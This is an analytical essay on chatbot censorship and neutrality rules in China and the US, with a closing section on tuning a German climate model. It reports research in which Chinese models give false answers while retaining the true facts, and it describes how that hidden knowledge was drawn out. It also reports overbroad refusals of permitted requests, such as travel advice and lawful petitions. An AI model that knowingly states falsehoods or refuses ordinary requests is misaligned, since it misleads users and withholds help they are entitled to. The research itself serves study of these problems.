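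The standard also calls for a bank of at least 500 test questions that the model must refuse and another of at least 500 that it must not refuse. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't comply by making a chatbot refuse everything about Chinese politics. The chatbot has to answer many such questions without harming the national image, which is easiest to do by leaving things out.

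The standard comes close to mandating one-sided checking. Its list of risks includes harm to the nation's image but not undeserved praise of the nation. An examiner could in principle count a flattering falsehood as "false and harmful information", but the standard describes accuracy as agreement with "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". Where the state controls the press, mainstream perception is a poor check on what the state says about itself.

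### Refusals, omissions and false statements

Pan and Xu asked nine models, four from China and five from the United States, 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked most models each question 100 times, in separate conversations. The table shows the results for questions in Chinese.

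| Model | Year tested | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% | 8% |
| Three GPT models | 2023 and 2025 | under 3% | 6–10% |
| Two Llama 2 models | 2023 | under 3% | not measured |

The difference in refusals is very large, but the difference in accuracy is less consistent, because BaiChuan and ChatGLM were in the same range as the GPT models. However, if BaiChuan's 8% is a share of all its responses, including refusals, then about 21% of the answers it did give were completely inaccurate. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

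Pan and Xu labeled any answer that left out the key facts "completely inaccurate," so the label covers several kinds of failure. An answer about the journalist Gao Yu, for example, had to mention her arrest to avoid the label. One Chinese model's answer about internet censorship was that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law," with no mention of the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites. Another model's answer about Wei Jingsheng, a democracy activist, was that no official information in China identified him as one. A third model's answer described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

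A user who gets a refusal learns nothing about Liu, but knows that the question went unanswered and can look elsewhere. An omission is harder to notice because every sentence in the answer may be true. A false statement leaves the user misinformed, and a user who knows nothing about Liu has no reason to doubt it. All three can be suppression, since each can withhold a well-supported answer, but a count of refusals misses the other two.

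The most absurd answer, that Liu is a Japanese physicist, is also weak evidence of a deliberate change. Chinese state media do not describe him that way, and a censor would gain little from the claim. More likely, the training data contained very little about him and the model generated a false answer, as language models do with obscure people. Someone may still have caused that gap by removing documents about Liu from the training data.

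### Missing text or deliberate tuning

Chinese censors have deleted posts and pages for decades, so a model trained mostly on the Chinese internet will have little training data about protests and dissidents. Its developer could then produce a badly informed chatbot without restricting anything. Refusal counts do not rule this out, because Pan and Xu identified refusals partly by searching short answers for phrases such as "I cannot", "sorry" and "I do not know". The last of these is the correct response from a model that lacks the information.

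The researchers used two comparisons to test whether gaps in Chinese text caused the refusals. In the first, they asked the same questions in English. If the gaps were the cause, a Chinese model should do much better in English, where accounts of the Tiananmen protests are plentiful, and an American model should do much worse in Chinese. Refusals were more common in Chinese, but the language mattered much less than the developer's country. GPT-4o refused none of the questions in Chinese.

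The second comparison used 30 of the 145 questions, ones that Pan and Xu judged less sensitive, on topics that the censored Chinese search engine Baidu also covers. If Chinese models refused more because they are less capable, or because their makers prefer short, cautious answers, the same differences should appear on ordinary political questions. On these 30, the gap in refusals was much smaller and the answers were similar in length. Pan and Xu compared the 30 with the full set of 145, which includes them, so the contrast with the other 115 must be sharper than the published one.

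Together, the comparisons make it unlikely that censored Chinese text explains most of the gap, but they cannot separate the effects of post-training from those of filtering the training data. A developer who removes sensitive documents from both the English and Chinese training data would get a model that does badly in both languages, and the 2025 standard tells developers to filter all their training data. Such filtering would also be a deliberate change, made before post-training.

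Pan and Xu are careful about the cause, since their study is observational and cannot show how DeepSeek would have developed without Chinese law. They point out that ChatGLM, which refused least often of the Chinese models, was the only one whose tested version came out before the Measures took effect. It also came from an academic setting, which may explain the difference just as well.

Parts of the study are dated. The Human Rights Watch reports end in 2022, the government blocked the Wikipedia pages before mid-2015, and three of the four Chinese models are from 2023. The percentages describe the models tested and may not hold for current ones.

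Some refusals probably serve no purpose. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused. They suspect a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong triggered the refusal. Officials are unlikely to object to tourists at Mutianyu, so this looks more like an overly broad filter than a deliberate decision to block the advice.

### Facts that the model retains

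Showing that the missing facts are still in the model rules out ignorance more directly. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied two freely downloadable models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They wrote 90 test questions on 12 subjects, including the Tiananmen protests, the banned religious movement Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. They compared the models' answers with more than 1,500 reference facts.

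The Qwen3 models often gave false answers. When asked how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur traditions, one replied that the government had always been committed to protecting them. But when the researchers repeated a question, the same model occasionally answered it correctly and in detail.

A model can answer a yes/no question correctly by luck, but not a question that asks for specific details. One question asked which symbols people in China use to remember 4 June 1989, and the reference facts included candles, the Goddess of Democracy statue and the photograph of "Tank Man". A model that had never read about the protests would be very unlikely to name the statue. If it names the statue even once without searching the web, the information must have been in its weights even when it gave a false answer.

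The researchers also showed the models their own answers, as if another model had written them, and asked whether the answers were accurate. The Qwen3 models judged them almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini, an American model without the same restrictions. A model that gave a false answer out of ignorance should not be able to recognize it as false afterwards. The result was weaker when the researchers asked the models directly whether their last answer had been inaccurate. The smaller Qwen3 model said yes more often after true answers than after false ones.

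Casademunt and colleagues also drew out much of the missing knowledge. Over ten answers to each question, the smaller model's answers normally included 26% of the reference facts, compared with 73% under the most effective method. That method involved no material about the sensitive subjects, so it could not have taught the model those facts.

The study is weaker evidence of how often Qwen3 gives false answers. The researchers began with 960 candidate questions, kept the 100 that the larger model answered least accurately, and set ten of those aside for development. A high rate of falsehoods on the other 90 is partly a result of that choice, and is little guide to how Qwen3 would do on a random sample of questions about China. The selection matters less for three larger Chinese models that the researchers tested later, DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5, because the questions weren't chosen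 based on those models' mistakes. All three still scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty.

The reference facts may also be wrong, because they came from another language model. GPT-4.1 mini answered each question 20 times, and the researchers kept only facts that appeared in at least three answers and that Google's Gemini then confirmed. This removes occasional inventions, but not errors that the American models share. Such errors hardly matter for the statue and the photograph, which anyone can look up. For disputed matters, such as the number of people detained in Xinjiang, a critic would need documents and witness accounts before calling Qwen3's answer false.

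The same caution applies to the models' judgements of their own answers, which may only reflect the majority view in their training text. The researchers also made this test easier by leaving out ambiguous answers when they scored it. The finding is good evidence that the models contain a second account different from the one they usually give, but it takes evidence from outside the models to show which account is right.

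Finding no retained facts also doesn't show that a developer suppressed nothing. A search might find none if the developer suppressed an answer by training the model on invented documents, the method Slocum and colleagues tested, or by filtering out every document that mentioned the answer.

### State media in the training data

A model can also learn two conflicting accounts without its developer's help. If it is trained on thousands of state newspaper articles about Xinjiang and a smaller number of foreign reports, it may repeat the state's account in some answers and the foreign account in others. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the effect of such articles on models that the Chinese government does not regulate.

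They searched a public collection of web text that developers use for training. About 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, overlapped heavily with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is around 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned China's leaders or political institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still have taken in most of them.

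The researchers gave Llama 2, an American model, extra training on the articles to test their effect. After 6,400 scripted articles, it gave a more favourable answer about the Chinese government than the original model almost 80% of the time. The original Llama 2 answered in Chinese that China is an autocracy, but the version trained on 64,000 articles answered that China is a democratic country. Ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect.

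Commercial models show a similar slant. Human judges compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions without knowing which was which. They found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, but split about evenly on subjects unrelated to China. Waight and colleagues also studied 37 other countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Models tended to describe governments more favourably in the local language where the press was less free.

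The researchers acknowledge that each of these results has other possible explanations, and that nobody has a commercial model trained without state media to compare with. English answers aren't a neutral baseline either, so when the Chinese answer is more favourable, it may be too kind or the English one may be too harsh.

This does not meet the definition of suppression, because nobody changed a model in response to an unwelcome output. OpenAI did not alter GPT-3.5 to please Beijing, and Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. The Chinese state suppressed information in newspapers and on websites, and the models were trained on the resulting text. Users may get the same slanted answer whether it comes from suppression or from training data, but a developer can't fix slanted data by undoing a change and has to find better sources.

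The case is different once a developer knows about the slant. A company that finds a factual error copied from state media, and has evidence against it, can correct it. If the company keeps the error because the Chinese market is valuable, its decision still falls outside the definition because it has not changed the model, but users would have good reason to complain. Waight and colleagues fear that a government could also start publishing articles to influence chatbots, which would be a deliberate attempt to change models from outside.

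State media in the training data explain a chatbot's false answers better than its refusals. No newspaper article contains the apology that ChatGLM gave in response to Pan and Xu's questions, that "as an AI assistant" it could only provide objective information. Developers train models to refuse, or add filters that block the answers. A refusal to discuss Falun Gong is therefore good evidence that developers intervened, whereas a false sentence about Uyghur traditions might come from post-training or from the *People's Daily*.

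### Restrictions in other countries

Chinese officials could fairly reply that developers everywhere restrict what their chatbots say. American companies train models to refuse requests for help with weapons, fraud and harassment, and much of the Chinese list covers similar requests. If Chinese models are simply cautious, a high refusal rate on political questions proves little.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with four Chinese and four American models, all much newer than most of Pan and Xu's. They matched 58 harmful political requests, such as for help rigging an election, with 58 non-political ones of similar severity. The Chinese models refused the political requests relatively more often, and the gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points wider for the political requests than for the non-political ones.

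That result is weak. About 17 of the 70 ways to split the eight models into two groups of four gave a gap at least as wide (p = 0.243). The difference disappeared when the researchers left out two of the American models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The study therefore gives no firm evidence that Chinese models single out politics in requests for help with serious harm.

The researchers found a much clearer pattern when they changed only where a request was set. All the requests were for help with lawful, peaceful activities, such as petitioning or writing a statement of opinion.

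| Share refused | Set in China | Set in another country | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| American models | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, planned a petition for a Canadian city but refused to do the same for Chinese cities and directed the user to official channels. Only the city had changed, so general caution can't explain the refusal. The Chinese models also refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of a government and 24% of requests merely to express support, so the restriction isn't limited to criticism.

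American models showed a smaller version of the same pattern. They may refuse because a user who organises a protest in Beijing could end up in prison, and Chinese developers could offer that reason too. But it would not justify refusing to write about well-documented facts for readers abroad. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked models to write social media posts for *InfoOps Bench*, a test by a firm that monitors state propaganda. Most of the Chinese models complied 55 to 78 percentage points less often when the posts were based on factually grounded claims critical of China than when they were based on comparable harmless claims. The exception was GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, so a developer's nationality does not determine how its model behaves.

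The objection is weakest for false statements. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent withholds dangerous help without telling anyone that nerve agents are harmless, and the restriction works just as well if the developer announces it. A chatbot that says Uyghur traditions are fully protected prevents no comparable harm, and the claim persuades only users who don't know that the developer has restricted the subject. A refusal to discuss the 1989 protests falls between these two cases. It withholds a well-supported answer and may be suppression, but the developer could at least be open about it.

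Openness about restrictions matters more when a model is used outside China. The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, but people elsewhere can download Qwen3 and build products on it. US disclosure rules now cover changes that developers make for foreign governments, but a school in Brazil that uses a history tutor based on Qwen3 may never learn which subjects Alibaba restricted. Its pupils would get the false answers without any sign that a Chinese regulation might be the cause.

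## The US government's demand for truthful and neutral AI

The United States has no national law like China's on what chatbots may tell the public, but since 2025 federal agencies have had orders to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. The government is a large customer, so developers that want its business have a reason to change their models' answers, and officials have some say over which changes count as improvements.

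### The order and the budget office's memorandum

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. The order sets out two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids it to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless users ask for those judgments or can readily see them.

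Trump also told the budget office to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results. A company could arguably instruct its chatbot to argue for lower taxes and still comply, as long as users could read the instruction. But disclosure does not excuse a false answer to a factual question. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the problem in time, the vendor pays for removing the model.

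The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04), issued on 11 December 2025, requires agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data (often called a model card), user guides, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Large developers already give most of this material to their ordinary customers, and it contains little information about why a model answers as it does.

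An agency that wants to know more can ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, the methods and results of bias tests, and any changes made by a reseller. It can also ask what the developer changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. That question covers restrictions imposed by Chinese law as well as changes made for the European Union or California. The list of what an agency can ask for does not include changes made to please the federal government itself.

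Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The memorandum exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### How agencies have applied the principles

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) came out on 8 May, about two months after the deadline. It contains a clause for new contracts in which AI is a main part of the purchase. Contractors must test for political bias, where feasible with pairs of prompts that differ only in their political slant, and the government defines or approves the test questions. They must repeat the checks every year and, at their own expense, fix any bias that officials identify. If they fail, the department can withhold payment or stop using the model.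 For now the clause excludes contracts under which outside organisations run the department's laboratories, because the department found the policy hard to apply to research.

The Department of Energy's clause goes further than Trump's order in one respect. The order forbids judgments that a developer encodes intentionally, while the clause requires that a model's default answers do not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or "viewpoint", whatever the developer intended. Officials can test for this more easily because they don't have to prove intent. But the clause makes no exception for viewpoints that are factually wrong.

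The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, revised its proposed contract clause several times. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles. It also let officials test a model with their own questions at any time, without disclosing the questions or the methods. The June draft was stricter and required contractors to ensure compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. Venable (2026), another law firm, notes that the draft listed the selection of training data among the ways a contractor must not embed ideological judgments.

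Every developer has to select training data, and the trade group ACT (2026) asked GSA not to treat ordinary, good-faith decisions as violations. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that a coalition of contractors added that companies running someone else's model cannot guarantee its neutrality.

GSA softened much of this. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the final clause, mandatory from 19 October 2026, no longer bans embedded partisan judgments and requires only "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers. Contractors must tell the government within seven days about a change that materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful. Officials can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time.

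A day later the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates that they can adapt to the risk of each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had separately ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity". A critic quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asked what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions. Nobody can look up those intentions, and giving equal space to two guesses about them would not make either more reliable.

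### Where balance is an error

Truth-seeking and neutrality can conflict when a factual question has a well-supported answer, because a balanced reply can be wrong. Balance is a reasonable target for questions of values, where people can agree on all the facts and still disagree.

Suppose an official asks a chatbot whether people have caused most of the warming since the nineteenth century. The evidence strongly supports answering yes. The UN climate panel's 2021 assessment estimated human-caused warming at about 1.07°C by the 2010s, almost exactly the amount scientists had observed. If the chatbot devoted half its answer to the idea that the warming is mostly natural, it would present a poorly supported claim as equal to a well-supported one, an error known as false balance.

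A plain yes satisfies truth-seeking, and it satisfies neutrality as Trump's order defines it, because no developer has manipulated the answer. But under the Energy Department's wording, someone who believes the warming is natural could complain that the model disadvantages their viewpoint. The contractor could reply that the same clause requires factual answers, but the clause does not rank the two duties.

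The official might then ask whether the United States should cut its emissions faster. The answer depends partly on how much people today owe to later generations, which measurements cannot settle. A neutral chatbot would set out the main positions without choosing one. If the official asked how much the planet will warm, a truth-seeking chatbot would give a range, since scientists have narrowed the possibilities but have not agreed on a single number.

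The question of whether the rich should pay more tax divides in the same way. It is mostly about fairness, so a chatbot that simply says yes fails the neutrality test. But people who ask it often want to know what the rich pay now, and tax records answer that. In 2022 the top 1% of US taxpayers received about 22% of reported income and paid about 40% of federal income tax. Some supporters of higher taxes might prefer a chatbot to leave these figures out, but doing so for their sake would suppress a well-supported answer. The chatbot should add that the figures exclude payroll taxes and gains on unsold assets, because those exclusions affect what the figures mean.

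Much therefore depends on who decides which questions are matters of fact and which are matters of viewpoint. A developer, or an official who writes the test, can treat an unwelcome fact as just one view among several, or present a view they want to impose as fact.

### Tests of neutrality

OpenAI published its own test of political bias in October 2025. It used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic worded in several ways, from charged liberal to charged conservative. An AI model graded the answers for five faults, including expressing personal political opinions and covering only one side of a subject that had more than one legitimate perspective. If the grader wrongly treated a well-supported fact as one perspective among several, it would reward false balance. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that under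 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies to real users showed any sign of political bias, but most of those conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is a poor measure of bias in political answers.

Anthropic followed in November 2025 with a test of 1,350 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair requested the same task from opposing political positions, such as one essay in favour of Republican health policy and one in favour of the Democrats'. Anthropic's own model Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two replies were equally thorough and willing. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), GPT-5 (89%) and Meta's Llama 4 (66%). Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was grading its own product, but it published the test so that others could run it.

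This method is good at catching a model that helps one side and lectures the other. It does not check whether the essays are true, so a model could invent statistics for both parties and still get a perfect score. It could also penalise accuracy. If a model had to write one essay arguing that people cause most global warming and another arguing that they don't, an accurate model would add more caveats to the second and might lose points for it.

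Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that the Post compared six models in June 2026, using questions designed by researchers. The questions' subjects included taxes on the wealthy, government health insurance, the death penalty and trans rights. The Post sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results.

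| Model | Developer | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 70% |
| Arya | Gab, a right-wing social network | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in the other 93% of its answers. In one answer, GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 30 answers per model. If so, Claude and Grok differ by only one answer, which could be chance. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large to be chance.

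Grok 4's 96% in Anthropic's test and Grok 4.3's 40% here are compatible, even apart from the change of version. A model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still favour one side when answering an open question. Bias in answers to open questions probably affects more people, since most users do not request partisan essays.

The Decoder objects that on some of the topics tested, right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights. The point about science is a serious problem for the scoring. Suppose a test has 30 questions, of which 24 are about values and six have well-supported factual answers. Four of those answers happen to suit the left and two the right. An ideal model would balance the 24 and answer the six correctly, so it would give both sides on 80% of the questions, only the left's position on 13% and only the right's on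 7%. A model that gave both sides on every question would score 100% but mislead its users on six of them. The ideal model would also appear to lean left, solely because of which facts the test's author chose.

That cannot justify most of GPT-5.5's score. It supported higher taxes on the wealthy and a single government health insurer, and argued against the death penalty, and no measurement shows that these positions are correct. But Gemini's 93% could reflect either good judgement or a habit of giving both sides of every question. It was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer territory, which was that doing so could strengthen the economy. Somebody would have to score Gemini's answers to settled factual questions separately to find out which explanation is right.

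Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and checked the answers for accuracy as well as bias. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The headline figure, that 90% of those answers failed, combines accuracy, bias and choice of sources, so an answer could be entirely true and still fail.

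Public opinion is another possible yardstick. The Decoder points out that a majority of Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, and Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, found that ChatGPT's values differ from the average American's. This is useful evidence that a chatbot does not represent its users, but public opinion cannot establish facts, because a popular belief can be false. Even on values, a model that always sided with the majority would not be neutral.

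### Truthfulness training and the left

Training models to be truthful might cause some of their political lean. If so, the government's two principles would conflict even if nobody tried to encode an ideology. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* by studying reward models, which grade sample answers during post-training.

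The researchers trained reward models on four collections of paired true and false statements, which covered encyclopaedia facts, school science, common misconceptions and simple everyday facts. They used each collection with base models of three sizes, for 12 combinations of collection and size. The reward models scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements got higher scores on average, and the gap usually grew with the size of the model.

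The size of the effect is hard to interpret because reward scores have no natural unit, but comparing topics is easier. Each number in the table is the paper's overall estimate plus its estimate for that topic. A negative number means left-leaning statements scored higher.

| Topic | Right-leaning score minus left-leaning score |
|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 |
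| Climate change | −0.07 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 |

The table gives little support to the idea that learning to recognise truth moves a model left because the left is right about more of the facts. The evidence most clearly favours one side on climate change, yet the gap is three times larger for labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. The idea might still hold for some statements, since claims about what unions do to wages are partly factual.

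Fulay and colleagues tested two other explanations for the lean. The first was political content in the training data, but this made up about 2% of one collection and under 1% of the others, and the lean remained after they removed it. The second was style. If false statements and right-leaning ones both used "not" more often, a model might learn to rate statements containing it lower. A very simple model based only on sequences of up to three words showed a similar lean on the everyday facts, so style may explain that part of the result. The simple model did not show the same pattern on the other three collections.

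Two possible explanations remain. The base models may have absorbed political associations from their original training text, and the truthfulness training may have brought these out. GPT-3.5 may also have argued more plausibly for the left than for the right in the political statements it wrote. Repeating the test with statements written by committed people from each side, sorted into factual claims and value judgements, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

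The largest model the researchers trained had 6.9 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the experiment is best treated as evidence about older models. The Post's results are loosely consistent with the experiment but do not confirm it, since commercial developers train their models for many goals besides truthfulness. If the effect is real, a developer could train a model only for accuracy, without intentionally encoding any bias, and still fail the Energy Department's test.

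### The case for the rule and the case against it

Supporters of Trump's order say that developers had already built an ideology into their models. Their best example is from February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black Founding Fathers, a female pope, and Black or Asian German soldiers in the Second World War. The order cites an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, and attributes this to training that put DEI ahead of accuracy.

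Within days of the complaints, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. It explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The original aim was defensible, because image models tend to draw a doctor as a white man unless the user specifies otherwise, and many doctors are neither white nor male. But Google also applied the remedy to people whose appearance is known from paintings and photographs. Its explanation suggests carelessness more than a wish to hide the Founders' race, but the supporters are still right on their main point, that a preference about representation which users had not asked for made the answers false.

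The order's other examples vary in strength. It describes a model that refused to make images celebrating white people while making them for other races. Paired prompts would expose this clear double standard. The order also cites a model's answer that a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. That is an absurd moral judgement but not a factual error.

Fox News reports conservatives' complaints that most of the industry is a "black box" and notes that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have ties to the Democratic Party. Those ties could be a motive for bias, but they don't show that anyone acted on it. The Post's results are better evidence of a lean. They also suggest that executives' politics don't fully explain it, since Gab built Arya on "conservative principles" and it still leaned left. An earlier comparison of seven chatbots in Brookings' *Is the politicization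 of generative AI inevitable?* found that only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted.

Critics worry that officials will define the truth, and the order's description of DEI gives reason for that worry. It includes the "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex", which any honest developer should want to remove. But it also includes the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers study both and disagree about them, so a chatbot that accurately reported their findings might satisfy the truth-seeking principle while an official treated the same answer as dogma. The budget office left the words "such as DEI" out of its version of the principles, which makes the wording more even-handed.

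Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepts that the government should test models for bias. But in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), she says she does not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means and fears officials could use the label to reject a company whose answers they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final GSA clause leaves less room for political pressure than the drafts did, though an administration could still interpret "objectivity" broadly.

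The American rule is much narrower than the Chinese one. It applies to models the government buys, lets companies sell other models to the public, and does not ban harming the nation's image. But changing one model for everybody may be cheaper for a developer than maintaining a separate version for federal customers, in which case the public would also get the government's preferred answers.

Secret tests would make it hard to judge whether a change to a model corrected an error or removed a true answer. Under GSA's March draft, officials could have failed a model on questions that nobody outside the government had seen, and the vendor could have removed a true answer to pass. Publishing the questions in advance would let vendors train their models to pass. Officials could avoid both problems by publishing each set of questions after using it, along with the expected answers and the evidence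 for them. The tests would also need to cover facts that are unwelcome to the administration in office.

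## A German climate model that warmed too much

Outsiders can judge little about a government's secret chatbot tests, but the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg was much more open about its work on a climate model. Its scientists got a result they did not accept, changed the model until it no longer produced that result, and published what they had done. *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) describes the target the team chose, the changes it tried and its reasons.

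The unwelcome result was the model's equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. It is measured in kelvin (K), and a change of 1 K equals a change of 1°C. Doubling carbon dioxide traps roughly 4 extra watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, and the planet warms until it loses that much more heat to space. If it loses an extra 1.3 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, it has to warm by about 3 K. The extra heat lost per degree is the feedback parameter, λ, and sensitivity is the trapped heat divided by λ.

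Clouds have a large effect on λ. Low clouds reflect sunlight, so if they thin out as the world warms, the surface absorbs more heat. The planet then sheds less heat overall for each degree of warming, so λ is smaller and sensitivity is higher.

### Why climate models need tuning

Clouds are too small for a climate model to simulate directly, so modellers represent them with adjustable numbers, many of which nobody can measure. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) shows how much depends on these numbers. Clouds cool the Earth by about 20 watts per square metre, give or take several watts. An error of 1 watt per square metre in the planet's energy balance typically shifts a model's average temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 K. A model whose clouds are 5% too reflective could therefore simulate a world a degree too cold before modellers add any carbon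 dioxide.

To avoid this, modellers adjust the least certain parameters until the simulated planet gains and loses about the same amount of energy at a realistic temperature. Of 23 modelling centres that Hourdin and colleagues surveyed in 2014, 22 said they did this. Few scientists object to it, but tuning a model to match the warming of the past century is more contentious, because many people judge models by whether they reproduce that warming.

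### The corrected code

The institute had used its previous model, MPI-ESM, in the fifth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research centres run the same experiments and share the results. That model had a sensitivity of about 3.5 K. Afterwards the team found errors in the code for clouds, convection and turbulence, which kept the model from conserving energy properly and made it misrepresent grid boxes that were only partly cloudy. The team finished a corrected version of the atmosphere in October 2013 and soon discovered that its sensitivity had doubled to about 7 K. Low clouds over the tropics disappeared rapidly as the simulated world warmed.

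The unwelcome 7 K figure came from better code, but that did not necessarily make it more accurate. Hourdin and colleagues explain that developers usually choose a model's settings while its errors are still present, so the settings partly compensate for the errors. When someone removes an error, the settings still compensate for it, and the improved model can match observations less well than the old one. The same reasoning also casts doubt on the old figure of 3.5 K, which looked normal but came from a model that still contained the errors when it went into an international comparison.

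The team refused to put the errors back. It also couldn't offset some of the warming with stronger cooling from aerosols (tiny particles, many of them from pollution, that reflect sunlight and brighten clouds), because it had no suitable aerosol component at the time. So it decided to tune the sensitivity down towards 3 K.

Evidence against 7 K existed before the team changed the model. MPI-ESM had already warmed more than thermometers recorded over the twentieth century, and a model with twice the sensitivity would do worse. The evidence for 3 K in particular was much weaker. Mauritsen and Roeckner write that the target expressed the group's "collective experience" in 2014 and did not rest on elaborate reasoning about past warming or the Earth's true sensitivity.

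They add that the team discussed rejecting anything above 4 K and would "supposedly" have rejected anything below 2 K. In principle, these limits treat high and low results alike, but the team never got a version much below 3 K, so nobody knows whether it would have worked as hard to raise a low result as it did to lower a high one.

Mauritsen told the journal *Science* that the 7 K version was "a damn good model", according to an excerpt that a reader posted below Judith Curry's *Climate modelers open up their black boxes to scrutiny*. The *Science* article added that it was not the team's best representation of the climate. A model can simulate today's climate well and still be wrong about how clouds respond to warming.

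### An overnight test of sensitivity

The usual way to measure a model's sensitivity is to quadruple its carbon dioxide suddenly, simulate 150 years, estimate how much the model would eventually warm and divide that by two. The simulated ocean first needs hundreds or thousands of model years to reach a steady state, which takes weeks or months of computing, so the team could not do this after every adjustment.

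It used a shortcut that other researchers had proposed decades earlier. The scientists ran the atmosphere without a simulated ocean, once with normal sea surface temperatures and once with the whole sea surface 4 K warmer. Ten simulated years were more than enough to average out the weather, and both runs could finish overnight. The difference in heat lost to space, divided by the warming, gave an estimate of λ. The team then scaled the known sensitivity of the old model:

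ECS(new) ≈ ECS(old) × λ(old) / λ(new)

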